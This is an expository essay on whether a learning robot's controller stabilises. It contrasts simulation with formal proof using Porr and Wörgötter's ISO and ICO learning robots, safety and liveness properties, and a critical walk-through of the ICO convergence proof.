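# Proving that a robot's learning stabilises, compared with simulating it

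## A robot that changes its own controller, and two ways to ask what it will do

A learning robot changes its own controller while it works. The controller turns sensor readings into motor commands, and may be a program or an electronic circuit, for instance. In a robot without learning, the controller stays as the engineers designed it. For a learning robot, engineers choose a learning rule, which is the formula by which the robot changes its controller based on what it senses. They know this rule and the starting controller, but they still have to work out which controller the robot will have after an hour of driving, whether the controller will ever stop changing, and whether the robot will ever stop bumping into things.

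There are two main ways to find out what the robot will do without building it. We can simulate it on a computer, or describe it in exact mathematical terms and try to prove how it will behave.

### One robot

Bernd Porr and Florentin Wörgötter, then at the University of Stirling, built a learning robot simple enough to describe almost completely. *Isotropic Sequence Order Learning* (Porr and Wörgötter, 2003) reports that they modified a commercial robot 16 cm across and let it drive at about 0.45 metres per second around a 240 by 200 cm arena with three obstacles. The robot drives straight ahead when nothing is in its way. Three switches on its body close when it hits something, triggering a built-in reaction in which it backs off and turns away from the point of contact. It also has two infrared range finders, angled 70 degrees apart, which respond to anything closer than about 15 cm. At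 the start, the range finders have no effect on the motors.

The touch signal is a reflex signal: a late signal, such as touch or pain, that triggers a fixed built-in reaction. The range finders supply a predictive signal, an earlier one, such as sight or sound, that learning ties to the reaction. What makes a signal "predictive" here is just its place in time. A robot driving at a wall comes within 15 cm of it before it arrives, and at 0.45 metres per second, head on, that leaves about a third of a second. The reflex makes no use of this warning. It always comes "too late", as Porr and Wörgötter, in *Learning a Forward Model of a Reflex*, put it, because its trigger is the very event that the robot would have done better to avoid. (Their everyday comparison in the robot paper is a hot surface, where the radiating heat comes before the pain.)

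A simplified version of the robot, with one range finder, shows how learning closes this gap. The controller multiplies the range-finder signal by a weight, which is a number that the learning rule changes, and adds the result to the steering command. While the weight is zero, the signal has no influence, so the robot drives into the wall, touches it and retreats. The learning rule, isotropic sequence order (ISO) learning, here raises the weight a little when the range-finder signal comes shortly before the reaction to a touch. On the next approach, the robot begins to turn as soon as the range finder responds, but it turns too weakly and still hits the wall, which raises the weight again. After some more collisions, the weight is large enough for the robot to turn away before it touches the wall. The switches then stay open, so the pairing of signals that raised the weight no longer occurs.

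On the real robot, the interval between the range-finder signal and the touch depends on the robot's path, so Porr and Wörgötter passed each range finder's signal through ten filters tuned to different delays, from roughly 50 to 500 milliseconds. All twenty filtered signals feed both the steering and the speed, which makes forty weights to learn, all starting at zero. The robot learned quickly, needing no more than 20 pairings of early and late signals. In the trial whose weights the paper plots, the last collision came at 85 seconds.

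### The closed loop

The robot learns in a closed loop, meaning that its actions change what it senses next, and so what it learns next. Its weights determine when it turns, its turns determine which obstacles come within range of its sensors, and the learning rule changes the weights based on what the sensors register. By contrast, a program that learns from a fixed collection of photographs gets the same photographs whatever it has learned so far.

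Small differences at the start can therefore grow. If the robot is started from two spots a few centimetres apart, it may clip the corner of an obstacle in one run and just miss it in the other. It learns only from the collision, so its weights now differ between the two runs, and it takes later bends differently and meets different obstacles. Porr and Wörgötter saw the same robot, with the same learning rule, end up avoiding obstacles in different ways depending on the initial conditions. More commonly it kept driving around and steered clear of them. In other cases it stopped in front of an obstacle or rocked slightly back and forth there. Both behaviours succeed if the goal is to avoid collisions, but only the first would be useful in a robot vacuum cleaner, which has to keep moving to clean the floor.

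A closed loop can cause trouble even when a robot doesn't learn. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) describes a robot in a corner whose controller deals only with the obstacle it senses at that moment. The robot turns away from one wall, meets the other, turns back, and may go on like this indefinitely. Because its controller never changes, an engineer who has seen this failure once knows what to look for. In a learning robot, the loop also runs through the controller's weights, so time spent in the corner may change the controller itself.

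### What a test leaves unknown

Suppose an engineer tests the robot in a hundred drives on a Monday, and it touches nothing. If the controller is fixed, this is decent evidence about how the robot will behave the following Monday, at least in arenas like the one she used. As with all testing, there may be situations she never tried. Learning adds another problem, because she tested the robot with the weights it had that Monday. If the learning rule is still active, anything the robot has sensed since then may have changed them.

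On the real robot, learning did not quite stop once the touch switches no longer closed. In the plotted trial, the weight from the left range finder to the steering went on changing after the last collision. ISO learning treats all its input signals alike. When the robot approaches a wall at a slant, one range finder responds before the other, and the rule learns from that sequence even though no touch follows. The change was slower than before and may well be harmless, since Porr and Wörgötter never saw the weights grow uncontrollably, even in prolonged trials. Still, an engineer who tests the robot on Monday cannot tell from that test whether a slow drift will add up to a significant change by next week.

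She could avoid this problem by switching learning off once the robot has passed its test, which would leave her with an ordinary robot with a fixed controller. But it could no longer adapt when a motor wears or someone moves the furniture, which was the reason for having a learning robot. She could also record Monday's sensor readings and play them to later versions of the controller, though this would be a poor substitute for driving the robot again, because what it sensed depended on Monday's weights. With other weights, it would have turned elsewhere and sensed something different.

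### Computing some runs, or reasoning about all of them

Here, a run is everything that happens to the robot and its environment from one starting state. That state includes the robot's position, heading and weights, and the positions of the obstacles. The trial with its last collision at 85 seconds shows the beginning of a single run.

Simulation means computing individual runs of a model, each up to a finite time. For this robot, a program would keep track of the position, heading, weights and current state of the filters. At every step, it would work out what the sensors would register, combine this with the weights to get the motor commands, move the simulated robot a little way, and apply the learning rule. If each step covered 10 milliseconds, ten minutes of driving would take 60,000 steps, which is very little computation for a modern computer. So it is easy to try thousands of starting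 states and to test the effect of changing the learning rate or the layout of the arena.

The engineer can't simulate every starting state. If the robot can start at any whole centimetre in the 240 by 200 cm arena and face any whole-degree direction, there are about 17 million starting states, less those that would place it inside a wall or an obstacle. That count assumes that all learned weights start at zero and the obstacles are in one fixed layout, and a finer grid would increase it. Each simulation also has to end. If a weight is still rising slowly when a run ends at ten minutes, the engineer has to guess what it would do after that, and a ten-hour run would only postpone the problem to the eleventh hour.

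A proof starts instead from a formal model, which is a mathematically exact description of the robot, learning rule and environment. The result covers every run that the model allows, however long. As a toy example that is not part of ISO learning, suppose all weights start at 0, and whenever an update would push a weight above 1, the learning rule sets it to exactly 1. Then no weight ever exceeds 1, whatever the robot's starting position, the arena or the length of the run. This is true at the start and no update can make it false, so the proof doesn't require computing any runs.

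The example also shows that a proof may establish very little. A weight that never exceeds 1 can still fluctuate below it for ever, and the argument proves nothing about walls. Proving something about walls requires a model that includes the shape of the arena, the reach of the range finders, the speed of the robot, the learning rule, and how they all interact. Sometimes a person can work out the consequences from the equations, or a program can do so by model checking, which means automatically examining every reachable state of a formal model to decide whether a property holds on all runs. With either method, the proof tends to get harder as the model includes more of the real situation, which is one reason people simplify. Simulation usually handles messy detail better.

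Proof and simulation both usually study a model of the robot, possibly the very same equations, and neither studies the physical robot. For example, the Stirling machine's two motors were not fully balanced, so it moved in a curve when it should have set off in a straight line. A simulation with two equal motors would have computed the straight line, and a proof that assumed equal motors could have been valid without applying to Porr and Wörgötter's robot. Letting the motors in the model differ by some margin can fix this, but only if somebody thinks of it. Trials with the physical robot include the imbalance whether or not anyone has thought of it, but each trial shows only part of one run and can't be sped up.

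Specialists tend to want more than one method. In their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues judge that testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure that autonomous robots work correctly. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), who study robots that assist people, combine model checking with simulation-based testing because they consider each available technique too limited on its own.

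### The question

For this robot, learning rule and environment, we want to know whether learning settles on every run and whether the robot avoids collisions on every run.

"This robot" means its body, speed, sensors, built-in reflex and starting weights, and "this environment" means the arena and everything in it. An answer applies to that combination and may no longer hold if any part of it changes. For example, a proof for three fixed obstacles does not extend to a room that people walk through.

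A proof that the weights stop changing does not prove that the robot is safe, because the weights could settle at values that still let it scrape a wall now and then. The robot could also avoid every obstacle while a weight keeps drifting, as Porr and Wörgötter observed for as long as they watched, so a long stretch without collisions does not show that the weights have settled.

This robot learns by colliding. While its range-finder weights are zero, it will hit any wall straight ahead, so "it never collides" is false almost from the start. The most one can ask is that the collisions eventually stop for good. That may be enough for a light robot in an arena with padded walls, but it is clearly not enough for a heavy one that shares a corridor with people. In that case, the guarantee has to hold while the robot is still learning.

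Researchers have traditionally analysed closed-loop systems by simulation, as Miller, Kirwan and colleagues note in *Model checking for improved adaptive behaviour* (2013). Their group at Glasgow applied model checking to a robot that learns to avoid obstacles, and reported that this disproved an assumption drawn from extensive simulation.

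## What it means for learning to stabilise

Learning stabilises when it reaches a condition that then holds forever. The condition might concern the robot's weights or its behaviour, so an engineer who says that learning "has settled" could mean several things. Some are much easier to prove than others, and proving one may not prove the others.

The differences are easier to see in a simplified version of the Stirling robot with one range finder and one weight. The range finder gives 1 when an obstacle is within 15 cm and 0 otherwise, so the turning command equals the weight near an obstacle and is 0 elsewhere. The motors reach their top turning speed at a command of 1, so larger commands have the same effect. Suppose the robot turns in time to miss every wall if its weight is at least 0.8, and touches the wall if the weight is lower.

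### Five claims

An engineer might claim any of the following about this robot:

1. The weight stays bounded. There is some number that it never exceeds in size.
2. The weight converges to one value. However small a distance we choose, the weight eventually comes within that distance of the value and never leaves again.
3. The weight stays near a value. Once it has come within some fixed distance of the value, say 0.05, it never leaves.
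4. The behaviour stops changing, even if the weight still moves. The robot may drive around as much as before, but from now on the same sensor readings always lead to the same motor commands.
5. The behaviour settles on what the engineer wanted.

A bounded weight need not converge. Suppose every touch sets the weight to 0.9, after which it slowly decays. Once it has fallen below 0.8, the robot touches the next wall and the weight jumps back to 0.9. The weight never exceeds 0.9, but the robot keeps forgetting and relearning as long as it keeps meeting walls.

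A weight that converges can also move away from its final value after first reaching it. It could reach 0.9, drop to 0.1 after an odd sequence of signals, and then return to 0.9 for good. An engineer who looked only at the final weight would miss the period when the robot was hitting walls again. A weight that fluctuates forever between 0.88 and 0.92 doesn't converge, but it stays near 0.9, which is just as good for this robot.

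Flickering is not always harmless, though. If the weight moves between 0.79 and 0.81, it stays within 0.01 of 0.8, but the robot touches the wall on some approaches and misses it on others. How much movement is acceptable depends on the values at which a change in the weight affects the driving, which cannot be determined from the weights alone.

Above 1, however, the weight could grow without limit and this robot's behaviour would not visibly change, because the motors are already turning the robot as fast as they can. The behaviour can therefore stop changing even though the weight is neither bounded nor near any value.

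The behaviour may also settle on something nobody wanted, as when Porr and Wörgötter's robot came to a halt in front of an obstacle. Battle and Thompson (2018), in *A modal logic analysis of a line-following robot*, use model-checking tools to search for stable equilibria "that contain goal states". A line follower that had come to rest a metre from its line would be in equilibrium, but presumably not in a goal state.

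### A weight that looks settled

Suppose a weight starts at 0 and grows by 1 at the first step, 1/2 at the second, and 1/*n* at step *n*. After a million steps it is about 14.4, and each further step adds about a millionth. On a plot of the whole run, the last tenth of the curve would look flat to most people, because it rises by only about 0.1, less than one per cent of the plot's height.

The weight nevertheless grows without bound. The steps 1/3 and 1/4 together add more than 1/2, because each is at least 1/4. The next four steps, 1/5 to 1/8, are each at least 1/8, so they also add more than 1/2. This pattern continues forever, with each block of steps twice as long as the one before and adding more than 1/2. But the growth is extremely slow. Doubling the number of steps adds only about 0.69, and the weight passes 20 after about 272 million steps, which is about a month of driving at 10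 milliseconds a step.

Looking more closely at the plot may not help. A weight that grows by 1/*n*^1.1 at step *n* converges to about 10.6, but after a million steps it has reached only about 8.1, and its curve looks much like that of the weight that diverges. We can tell the two apart by their formulas, but nobody has such a simple formula for the weight at step *n* under a real learning rule in a closed loop.

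Rounding can also make a computer give the wrong answer. If a program stores the 1/*n* weight in the common 32-bit number format, the computed weight stops growing at about 15.4, after roughly two million steps. Near 15, neighbouring numbers in this format are about a millionth apart, and rounding removes any increase smaller than half that gap.

The opposite error affects ISO learning. Kolodziejski, Porr and Wörgötter (2008), in *Mathematical properties of neuronal TD-rules and differential Hebbian learning*, fed the rule pairs of pulses, with the predictive pulse 30 time steps ahead of the reflex pulse, and switched off the reflex pulse after 6,000 steps. According to the equations, a predictive pulse on its own leaves no lasting change in the weight, but in the computed run the weight kept drifting upwards. Kolodziejski and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the size of the time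 step, since the unwanted contribution dropped to zero when they sampled ten times as finely. They add that such fine sampling is often too demanding for real-time applications. The drift is therefore an artefact as far as the equations are concerned, but it will occur in a robot whose controller runs the coarse program.

### What a finite run can refute

Computer scientists met a similar problem in programs meant to run indefinitely. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished safety properties, meaning that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, meaning that something good eventually happens. Lamport later recalled that he was generalising two older questions about programs meant to finish, whether they can finish with a wrong answer and whether they finish at all. "Safety" is a technical term here and need not involve danger. For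 example, a safety property could be that a weight never exceeds 1.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave exact definitions of safety and liveness properties. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs on which it holds. For a safety property, every run that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run on which the property holds. For a liveness property, every finite beginning can be extended to a run on which the property holds.

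Temporal logic is a notation for such statements. G *p* means that *p* holds now and at every later moment, and F *p* means that *p* holds now or at some later moment. Put together, FG *p* means that from some moment on, *p* holds for ever, which is exactly what it is to stabilise. With these letters, three claims about the robot become:

- It never collides: G(no contact).
- It eventually stops colliding: FG(no contact).
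- Its weights eventually stop changing: FG(no weight changes).

F alone would be too weak for the second claim, because F(no contact) is true of any robot that is clear of the walls for a single moment, even one that hits a wall every ten seconds. The third claim is stricter than convergence. A weight that halves its distance to 1 at every step converges to 1 but never stops changing. Convergence to 1 means that FG(weight within *d* of 1) holds for every positive distance *d*.

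A single collision refutes G(no contact). *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* reports five-minute robot runs with four, six and no collisions. The runs with collisions violate the property, whatever the robot would have done next. A run without collisions proves only that none happened in those five minutes.

For FG(no contact), even a collision is inconclusive. However bad the robot's first hour is, the property holds if the robot never touches anything afterwards, and fails if it touches a wall once a day for ever. Alpern and Schneider illustrate this with a pair of properties. Adapted to the robot, one is that the weight eventually stays above 0.8 for ever, and the other is that it eventually stays below 0.8 for ever. They cannot both be true of the same run, but no finite beginning rules out either.

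A finite run can't refute even the claim that a weight stays bounded, unless the claim specifies the bound. A run in which the weight reaches 50 refutes "never exceeds 1" but not "never exceeds some number", since the number might be 51.

One solution is to set a deadline. *Verification and Validation (V&V) of Autonomous Robots* (Klauck, 2025), a lecture from Bosch's research division, requires a robot vacuum cleaner to dock within five seconds once it is close to its dock, which a tester can check with a stopwatch. Without the time limit, a failed test would not refute the requirement, because the robot might still dock later. Similarly, "no collisions after the first hour" is a safety property, and a collision in the 61st minute refutes it. A run without such a collision does not prove it, because the claim covers all the time after the first hour.

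Many requirements combine a safety property, which says that something must never happen, with a liveness property, which says that something must eventually happen. In "The robot reaches the dock, and touches nothing on the way", avoiding contact is the safety property and reaching the dock is the liveness property. A test can show that the robot touched something, but not that it will never arrive. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split into a safety property and a liveness property.

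### When a finite run does settle it

With some extra knowledge about the model, a finite computation can decide whether a claim holds for all future steps. Suppose the simulation is deterministic, meaning that each state determines the next, and the state at step 40,000 is identical to the state at step 25,000. The robot must then repeat the same 15,000 steps for ever. It will keep colliding if this loop contains a collision, and otherwise it will never collide again, at least in a run from this starting point. Likewise, a weight that changes within the loop will keep changing, even though it returns to the same value each time round.

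The argument requires the whole state to recur, including the weights, the signals still passing through the filters, and the positions of any moving obstacles. A robot that returns to the same corner with a slightly larger weight is in a different state. If the model includes random noise, the same state can lead to different behaviour, and the argument fails.

A digital computer has only finitely many states, so a deterministic simulation must eventually repeat itself. But the Stirling robot's forty weights alone, at 64 bits each, allow 2^2560 combinations, a number with 771 digits, so the simulation could run for a very long time before it repeats.

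The alternative is to prove the claim without waiting for a loop. For a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The cap on the weights in the earlier toy example was an invariant. Lamport used the same method for two processes that share a store of limited size, one adding messages and the other removing them. He showed that the number of messages starts within the limits and that no step of either process can take it outside them.

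Invariants alone do not show that anything eventually happens. For that, Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, point to what they call a well-foundedness argument, which relies on a quantity that can decrease only finitely many times. Suppose the cut-down robot starts with weight 0, every touch raises the weight by at least 0.1, and nothing ever lowers it. After eight touches, the weight is at least 0.8 and the robot misses every wall. At most eight touches are possible, and each one reduces the number left, so FG(no contact) holds on every run. The argument depends on the weight never falling, which cannot be taken for granted because an ISO learner can also unlearn what it has learned.

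Proofs of liveness usually also need to assume that the desired event has a chance to happen during the run. "The weight eventually reaches 0.8" is false for a robot that circles in the middle of the floor and never meets a wall. Lamport had to exclude runs in which only one process ever takes a turn before he could prove liveness, but his safety proofs held even with those runs included. Klauck warns that if such an assumption is too strong, it may rule out a realistic run on which the system fails, and the check will then pass.

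### Which starts, which arenas, which runs

The claim "the robot eventually stops colliding" is still incomplete because it doesn't specify which runs it covers. Miller and colleagues contrast a single experimental path with any execution of the system, but there are several choices in between.

The eight-touch argument covers every starting position, but many proofs cannot. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) covers every run of its model that begins with the robot at a standstill and not spinning. Some restriction is unavoidable, because a robot that starts at full speed one centimetre from a wall will hit it whatever its controller does. Whoever uses the proof has to make sure the real robot starts in one of the permitted states.

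The same choice arises for environments. A proof that learning converges in each fixed arena of a class does not show that it converges in an arena that changes within the class. Suppose the weight converges to 0.85 with the furniture in one layout and to 0.95 with it in another. If someone switches between the layouts every night, the weight may move back and forth for ever.

When chance plays a part, a property can also hold on almost every run, meaning with probability one, without holding on every run. RoboStar, a robotics software group at the University of York, studies a robot that has to cover a rectangular arena by walking at random from square to square. Suppose it picks one of the four neighbouring squares with equal probability at each step. It could shuttle between the same two squares for ever, so it does not cover the arena on every run. But the chance of going straight back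 twenty times in a row is about one in a trillion and shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, and the robot covers the whole arena with probability one.

Some temporal logics also have letters for this. *Formal Development of Reactive Agent-Based Systems* uses A for "all paths" and E for "there exists a path". For the random walker, EF(every square visited) is true and AF(every square visited) is false, but neither formula expresses that failure has probability zero. In practice, an engineer may accept an unlikely failure. One of Klauck's requirements for the vacuum cleaner is that its highest probability of getting stuck, over all the choices the model leaves open, stays below a threshold.

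Even if the robot's learning stabilises with probability one, its battery may run out first. RoboStar therefore also uses sampled runs to estimate how much battery capacity the robot needs to cover a 30 by 30 grid.

Each start can have its own time limit even if no single limit covers them all. For example, a robot might start one metre from an endless wall, drive at 0.45 metres per second, and learn everything it needs from its first touch. If it heads towards the wall at an angle of one degree, it arrives in about two minutes. At a hundredth of a degree it takes three and a half hours, and smaller angles take longer still. The collisions stop after a finite time from every start that leads to the wall, but no fixed number of hours is enough for all of them. A manufacturer who wants to train each robot before selling it needs a limit that covers every start.

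### Settled weights and avoided walls

Whether the weights stabilise is independent of whether the robot avoids collisions. Suppose the cut-down robot's learning rule adds 0.1 to the weight after every touch but never lets it exceed 0.5. After five touches the weight stops changing for good, so FG(no weight changes) holds. The behaviour has settled too, and a plot of the weight would look like successful learning. But the robot needs a weight of 0.8 to turn in time, so it hits every wall it approaches, however long it runs.

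If the weight starts at 1 and increases by 1/*n* at step *n*, whatever the robot senses, it grows without limit. But the robot turns as fast as it can from the beginning and never touches a wall, so G(no contact) holds.

A less artificial case is a robot whose motors wear, so that it needs a weight of 0.8 this month, 0.85 next month and 0.9 the month after. A learning rule that keeps up with the wear will keep changing the weight, and the robot will stay off the walls for as long as its motors can still turn it in time. If the weight stopped at 0.8, the collisions would come back. An engineer should therefore ask for this robot to keep avoiding walls while its weight changes, rather than for the weight to settle.

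## A convergence proof for one learning rule, and what happened on a real robot

Input correlation (ICO) learning, a successor to ISO learning, differs from it in a single factor. Porr and Wörgötter (2006), in *Strongly improved stability and faster convergence of temporal sequence learning*, offer a proof that the weights of an ICO learner stabilise in a closed loop. They also ran a few hundred simulations of a robot learning to find food, then gave a physical robot the same task. So for this rule we can compare what we learn from a proof, from simulations and from a physical robot.

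### From Hebbian learning to ISO and ICO

Both rules derive from Hebbian learning, named after Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when they are active together. In a robot's controller, the weights take the place of these connections.

Take a controller with one reflex signal and one predictive signal. Let u₀ and u₁ be these signals after filtering, w₀ and w₁ their weights, and v the output:

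v = w₀u₀ + w₁u₁

The Hebb rule changes the predictive weight at the rate

w₁′ = μ u₁ v

Here the prime stands for the rate of change over time, and the learning rate μ is a small number that sets how fast the robot learns. Substituting the first line into the second gives

w₁′ = μ w₀ u₁u₀ + μ w₁ u₁²

The first term is useful because it links the predictive signal to the reflex signal. The second, the self-correlation term, multiplies the predictive signal by itself. Since u₁² is never negative, a positive weight grows whenever its input is active, and the larger the weight, the faster it grows. If μu₁² is 0.01 at every step, the weight doubles about every 70 steps, even if the robot never touches anything.

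Engineers often add a term that reduces large weights. *Hardware Implementation of On‐Chip Hebbian Learning Through Integrated Neuromorphic Architecture* describes the best-known version, by Erkki Oja, which subtracts an amount proportional to the weight and to the square of the output. *Synaptic plasticity in a recurrent neural network for versatile and adaptive behaviors* describes a walking robot with a similar addition, called synaptic scaling. Porr and Wörgötter object that normalising or capping weights can cause other problems, and prefer to remove the self-correlation.

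ISO learning goes part of the way by replacing the output with its rate of change:

w₁′ = μ u₁ v′

The same substitution, with w₁ treated as constant while a signal passes, gives

w₁′ = μ w₀ u₁u₀′ + μ w₁ u₁u₁′

The weight still appears on the right-hand side, so its growth depends on its own size. But u₁′ is positive while the signal rises and negative while it falls. Over a pulse that starts and ends at zero, the gains and losses in the second term cancel exactly.

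They no longer cancel when a computer program calculates the rate of change as the current sample minus the previous one. Suppose the samples are 0, 1, 0. At the second sample the product is 1 × 1 = 1, and at the third it is 0 × (−1) = 0, so the total is 1 instead of 0. For any pulse, the total is half the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring samples, which is always positive. Sampling ten times as often makes each square about a hundred times smaller but produces ten times as many, so the error shrinks about tenfold. This error could produce the upward drift that Kolodziejski and colleagues saw in their computed ISO weights. It compounds because it is multiplied by the weight.

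Using a bank of filters creates another difficulty. If u₁ and u₂ are two filtered versions of the same range-finder signal, the rule for w₁ also contains the term μ w₂ u₁u₂′, which does not necessarily cancel, because the two filters peak at different times. In banks that engineers call orthogonal, the unwanted terms vanish as the learning rate approaches zero. But according to Kolodziejski and colleagues, suitable filters were only known in theory to exist, and nobody knew how to construct them. They conclude that ISO learning "should only be used with great care anymore".

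Porr and Wörgötter had already shown the effect of the learning rate in 2003. Using one filter, they paired a predictive pulse with a reflex pulse for 400,000 time steps and then switched off the reflex pulse. At a learning rate of 0.001 the weight roughly stopped growing, but at 0.01 it continued to grow. In a similar test with ten filters and different frequencies and spacing, even 0.001 was too high.

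ICO learning replaces the output with the reflex signal:

w₁′ = μ u₁ u₀′

The weight does not appear on the right-hand side of the ICO rule, so the self-correlation term is gone at any learning rate and with any filters. Porr and Wörgötter compared the ICO and ISO rules on pulses 25 steps apart, at a learning rate of 0.001. When they removed the reflex pulse after 100,000 steps, the ICO weight stayed constant, while the ISO weight kept increasing.

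The drawback of ICO learning is that the designer has to choose the reflex signal in advance. An ICO learner can learn only from that error signal, whereas in ISO learning a learned reaction can in turn serve as the reflex for a still earlier signal. This limitation matters little to an engineer who already knows that touching a wall is the error.

In a closed loop, though, the weight indirectly affects its own updates, because it influences the robot's steering, which affects both u₀ and u₁. A proof that learning stabilises on a robot therefore has to include the environment as well as the ICO formula.

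### The proof, step by step

The proof uses the z-transform, which turns a sequence of samples into a function of a variable z. Filtering a signal then means multiplying its transform by the filter's function, and delaying it by T steps means multiplying by z⁻ᵀ, so equations about a feedback loop become ordinary algebra. Capital letters stand for transformed signals.

A disturbance D, such as an approaching wall, affects the predictive sensor first and the reflex sensor T steps later. P₀ describes how the environment passes effects on to the reflex sensor, and H₀ is the robot's filter for that sensor's signal. P₁ and H₁ are the equivalents for the predictive sensor.

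Start with the reflex alone, so that w₁ = 0. The raw reflex signal X₀ consists of the delayed disturbance plus the effect of the robot's own reaction:

X₀ = z⁻ᵀDP₀ + w₀H₀P₀X₀

Solving for X₀ gives

X₀ = z⁻ᵀDP₀ / (1 − w₀H₀P₀)

If w₀H₀P₀ is −3 at some frequency, the reflex reduces the disturbance at that frequency to a quarter of its size. Porr and Wörgötter require a reflex that brings X₀ back to zero after every disturbance, though it may react late.

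Now add the predictive signal:

X₀ = DP₀(z⁻ᵀ + w₁H₁P₁) / (1 − w₀H₀P₀)

The reflex signal disappears if w₁H₁P₁ = −z⁻ᵀ, that is, if the predictive reaction arrives at the same time as the disturbance and exactly opposes it. One weight and one filter can rarely produce this, so the robots have filter banks.

Next comes the learning rule. The total change in the weight is a sum of products of two signals over time, and the z-transform has a simple expression for such correlations, in which one signal is multiplied by the other run backwards in time. Applied to ICO learning, this gives an equation with w₁ on both sides, because the reflex signal depends on w₁. Solving it and multiplying by H₁P₁ gives

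w₁H₁P₁ = z⁻ᵀ · G / (1 − G), where G = μF|DP₁H₁|²

F is the gain of the reflex loop, H₀P₀ / (1 − w₀H₀P₀). Porr and Wörgötter also include the delay in F, which doesn't change F's magnitude at any frequency. DP₁H₁ is the filtered predictive signal. Its magnitude is squared because the signal both drives changes in the weight and is multiplied by the weight.

The right-hand side blows up if G equals 1 at some frequency. To rule this out, Porr and Wörgötter require that

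μ|F||DP₁H₁|² < 1 at every frequency

The learning rate times the loop gain times the squared predictive gain must stay below one. If the loop gain never exceeds 2 and the predictive gain never exceeds 10, the learning rate must be below 1/200, or 0.005. Fitting a sensor that gives twice as strong a signal cuts this limit to a quarter, 0.00125.

The criterion is stricter than it needs to be, which is appropriate for a safety margin. For example, G = −5 fails the criterion, even though G / (1 − G) is then −5/6, which is harmless.

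### What the proof assumes

The calculation depends on several conditions, and a real robot may violate any of them:

- **The system is linear**, so that twice the signal produces twice the response. A touch switch is either open or closed, and a motor at top speed cannot respond to a larger command.
- **The reflex is stable and does the right thing.** *A differential Hebbian framework for biologically-plausible motor control* (2020) makes the same point about both ISO and ICO learning. They start from an established feedback controller, and if this has the wrong connections between inputs and outputs, learning fails.
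- **The disturbances are bounded, and the warning comes a fixed time T ahead.** On the Stirling robot the interval depended on the angle of approach.
- **The environment acts as a low-pass filter**, meaning that it passes on slow changes and damps fast ones. Both signals then die away after a disturbance.

The proof also assumes that motor commands feed back through the reflex sensor but not through the predictive one. In the equations, the predictive signal is DP₁, which contains the disturbance and the environment but no motor command. A robot that turns away from a wall, however, immediately changes its range finder's reading.

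### Where the argument is loose

Porr and Wörgötter define stability as convergence of the weights to a finite value. However, they apply a standard test for whether a system's output stays bounded, and a bounded weight need not converge. They also argue in general terms that the numerator of the weight formula is bounded, because both signals fade and their correlation should too. That seems reasonable for the filters they use, but it is closer to an expectation about environments than to a derivation.

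The treatment of the changing weight is a more serious problem. A robot multiplies each sample of the predictive signal by the weight's current value. But multiplying two functions in the z-domain corresponds to filtering one sequence with the other, which mixes samples from different times. The two operations agree if the weight is constant. If learning is slow, the weight hardly changes during one disturbance, and treating it as a plain factor is a fair approximation. But Porr and Wörgötter state that they allow any learning rate, and the approximation is worst when learning is fast. The learning rule has the same problem, because it multiplies two signals moment by moment.

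The published criterion is too weak when there are several filters. Porr and Wörgötter write one equation per weight, note that each has the same kind of denominator as before, and conclude that the old criterion still applies. But each equation also contains all the other weights, and solving them together puts the sum of the individual G values into the denominator. Two identical filters with G = 0.5 pass the test separately but together make the denominator zero. The criterion should instead require the sum of G over all filters to stay below one. For five equally strong filters, this limits the learning rate to a fifth of what the published criterion allows.

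The formula also gives the weight only after a first disturbance, for a robot that started with a predictive weight of zero. Putting this weight into the earlier equation shows that, if the same disturbance came again, the reflex signal would be its old value divided by 1 − G. When the criterion holds, 1 − G is less than 2 in size, so more than half of the reflex signal remains at every frequency. Even with G = −0.9, close to the limit, 53 per cent remains. This calculation therefore does not explain how a robot could learn from a single experience, which Porr and Wörgötter present as a central result of the analysis and which their simulated robot sometimes managed.

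If D stands for the whole series of disturbances in a robot's life instead of a single one, *n* identical pulses multiply |D|² by *n*² at frequency zero. Any fixed learning rate then violates the criterion after enough pulses, unless the loop or the predictive path blocks that frequency. So the proof supports a bounded weight after one disturbance, in a linear model and for reasonably slow learning, but it does not establish what happens after many disturbances.

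The later paper *Behavioral analysis of differential hebbian learning in closed-loop systems* (2010) reports analytical solutions for how simulated agents that learn by a related rule develop over time.

In the learning rule w₁′ = μ u₁ u₀′, the right-hand side is zero whenever the filtered reflex signal is constant. So if the robot eventually stops triggering its reflex for good, the weights stop changing once the last signal has left the filter. This is convergence in the full sense, and proving it requires none of the algebra above. It holds for any environment, linear or not.

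*Bootstrapping Concept Formation in Small Neural Networks* (2021) calls the ICO rule "intrinsically convergent", because learning stops as soon as the learned connection is strong enough to supersede the reflex. Kolodziejski and colleagues say more cautiously that the rule always converges if the reflex signal can be brought down to zero. A robot cannot meet this condition if its range finder reaches so short a distance that even the sharpest turn comes too late. It touches every wall it approaches, and each touch, coming shortly after the range-finder signal, raises the weight by about the same amount, so the weight grows for ever. The linear model cannot represent this robot, because in that model a larger weight always produces a stronger turn.

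### The simulated food disks

For the simulations, Porr and Wörgötter changed the task from avoidance to approach. A robot of 20 by 10 units drives around an arena of 600 by 400 units with a round "food disk" 20 units across. The disk emits a sound, which the robot uses to measure the difference between the disk's distances from its left and right microphones. This difference is the predictive signal, and it passes through five filters. When the robot drives over the edge of the disk, two touch detectors trigger a sharp turn towards the disk's centre. The reflex signal is the difference between the two detectors' outputs, so it is zero if the robot meets the disk head on. After each contact, the program moves the disk to a random place.

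A run counted as successful once the robot had made four contacts in a row with a reflex signal below 0.2 in size. The threshold is above zero because the robot and the disk sit on a coarse grid, and even a perfect approach often triggers one detector slightly before the other. Porr and Wörgötter ran a few hundred simulations with different learning rates.

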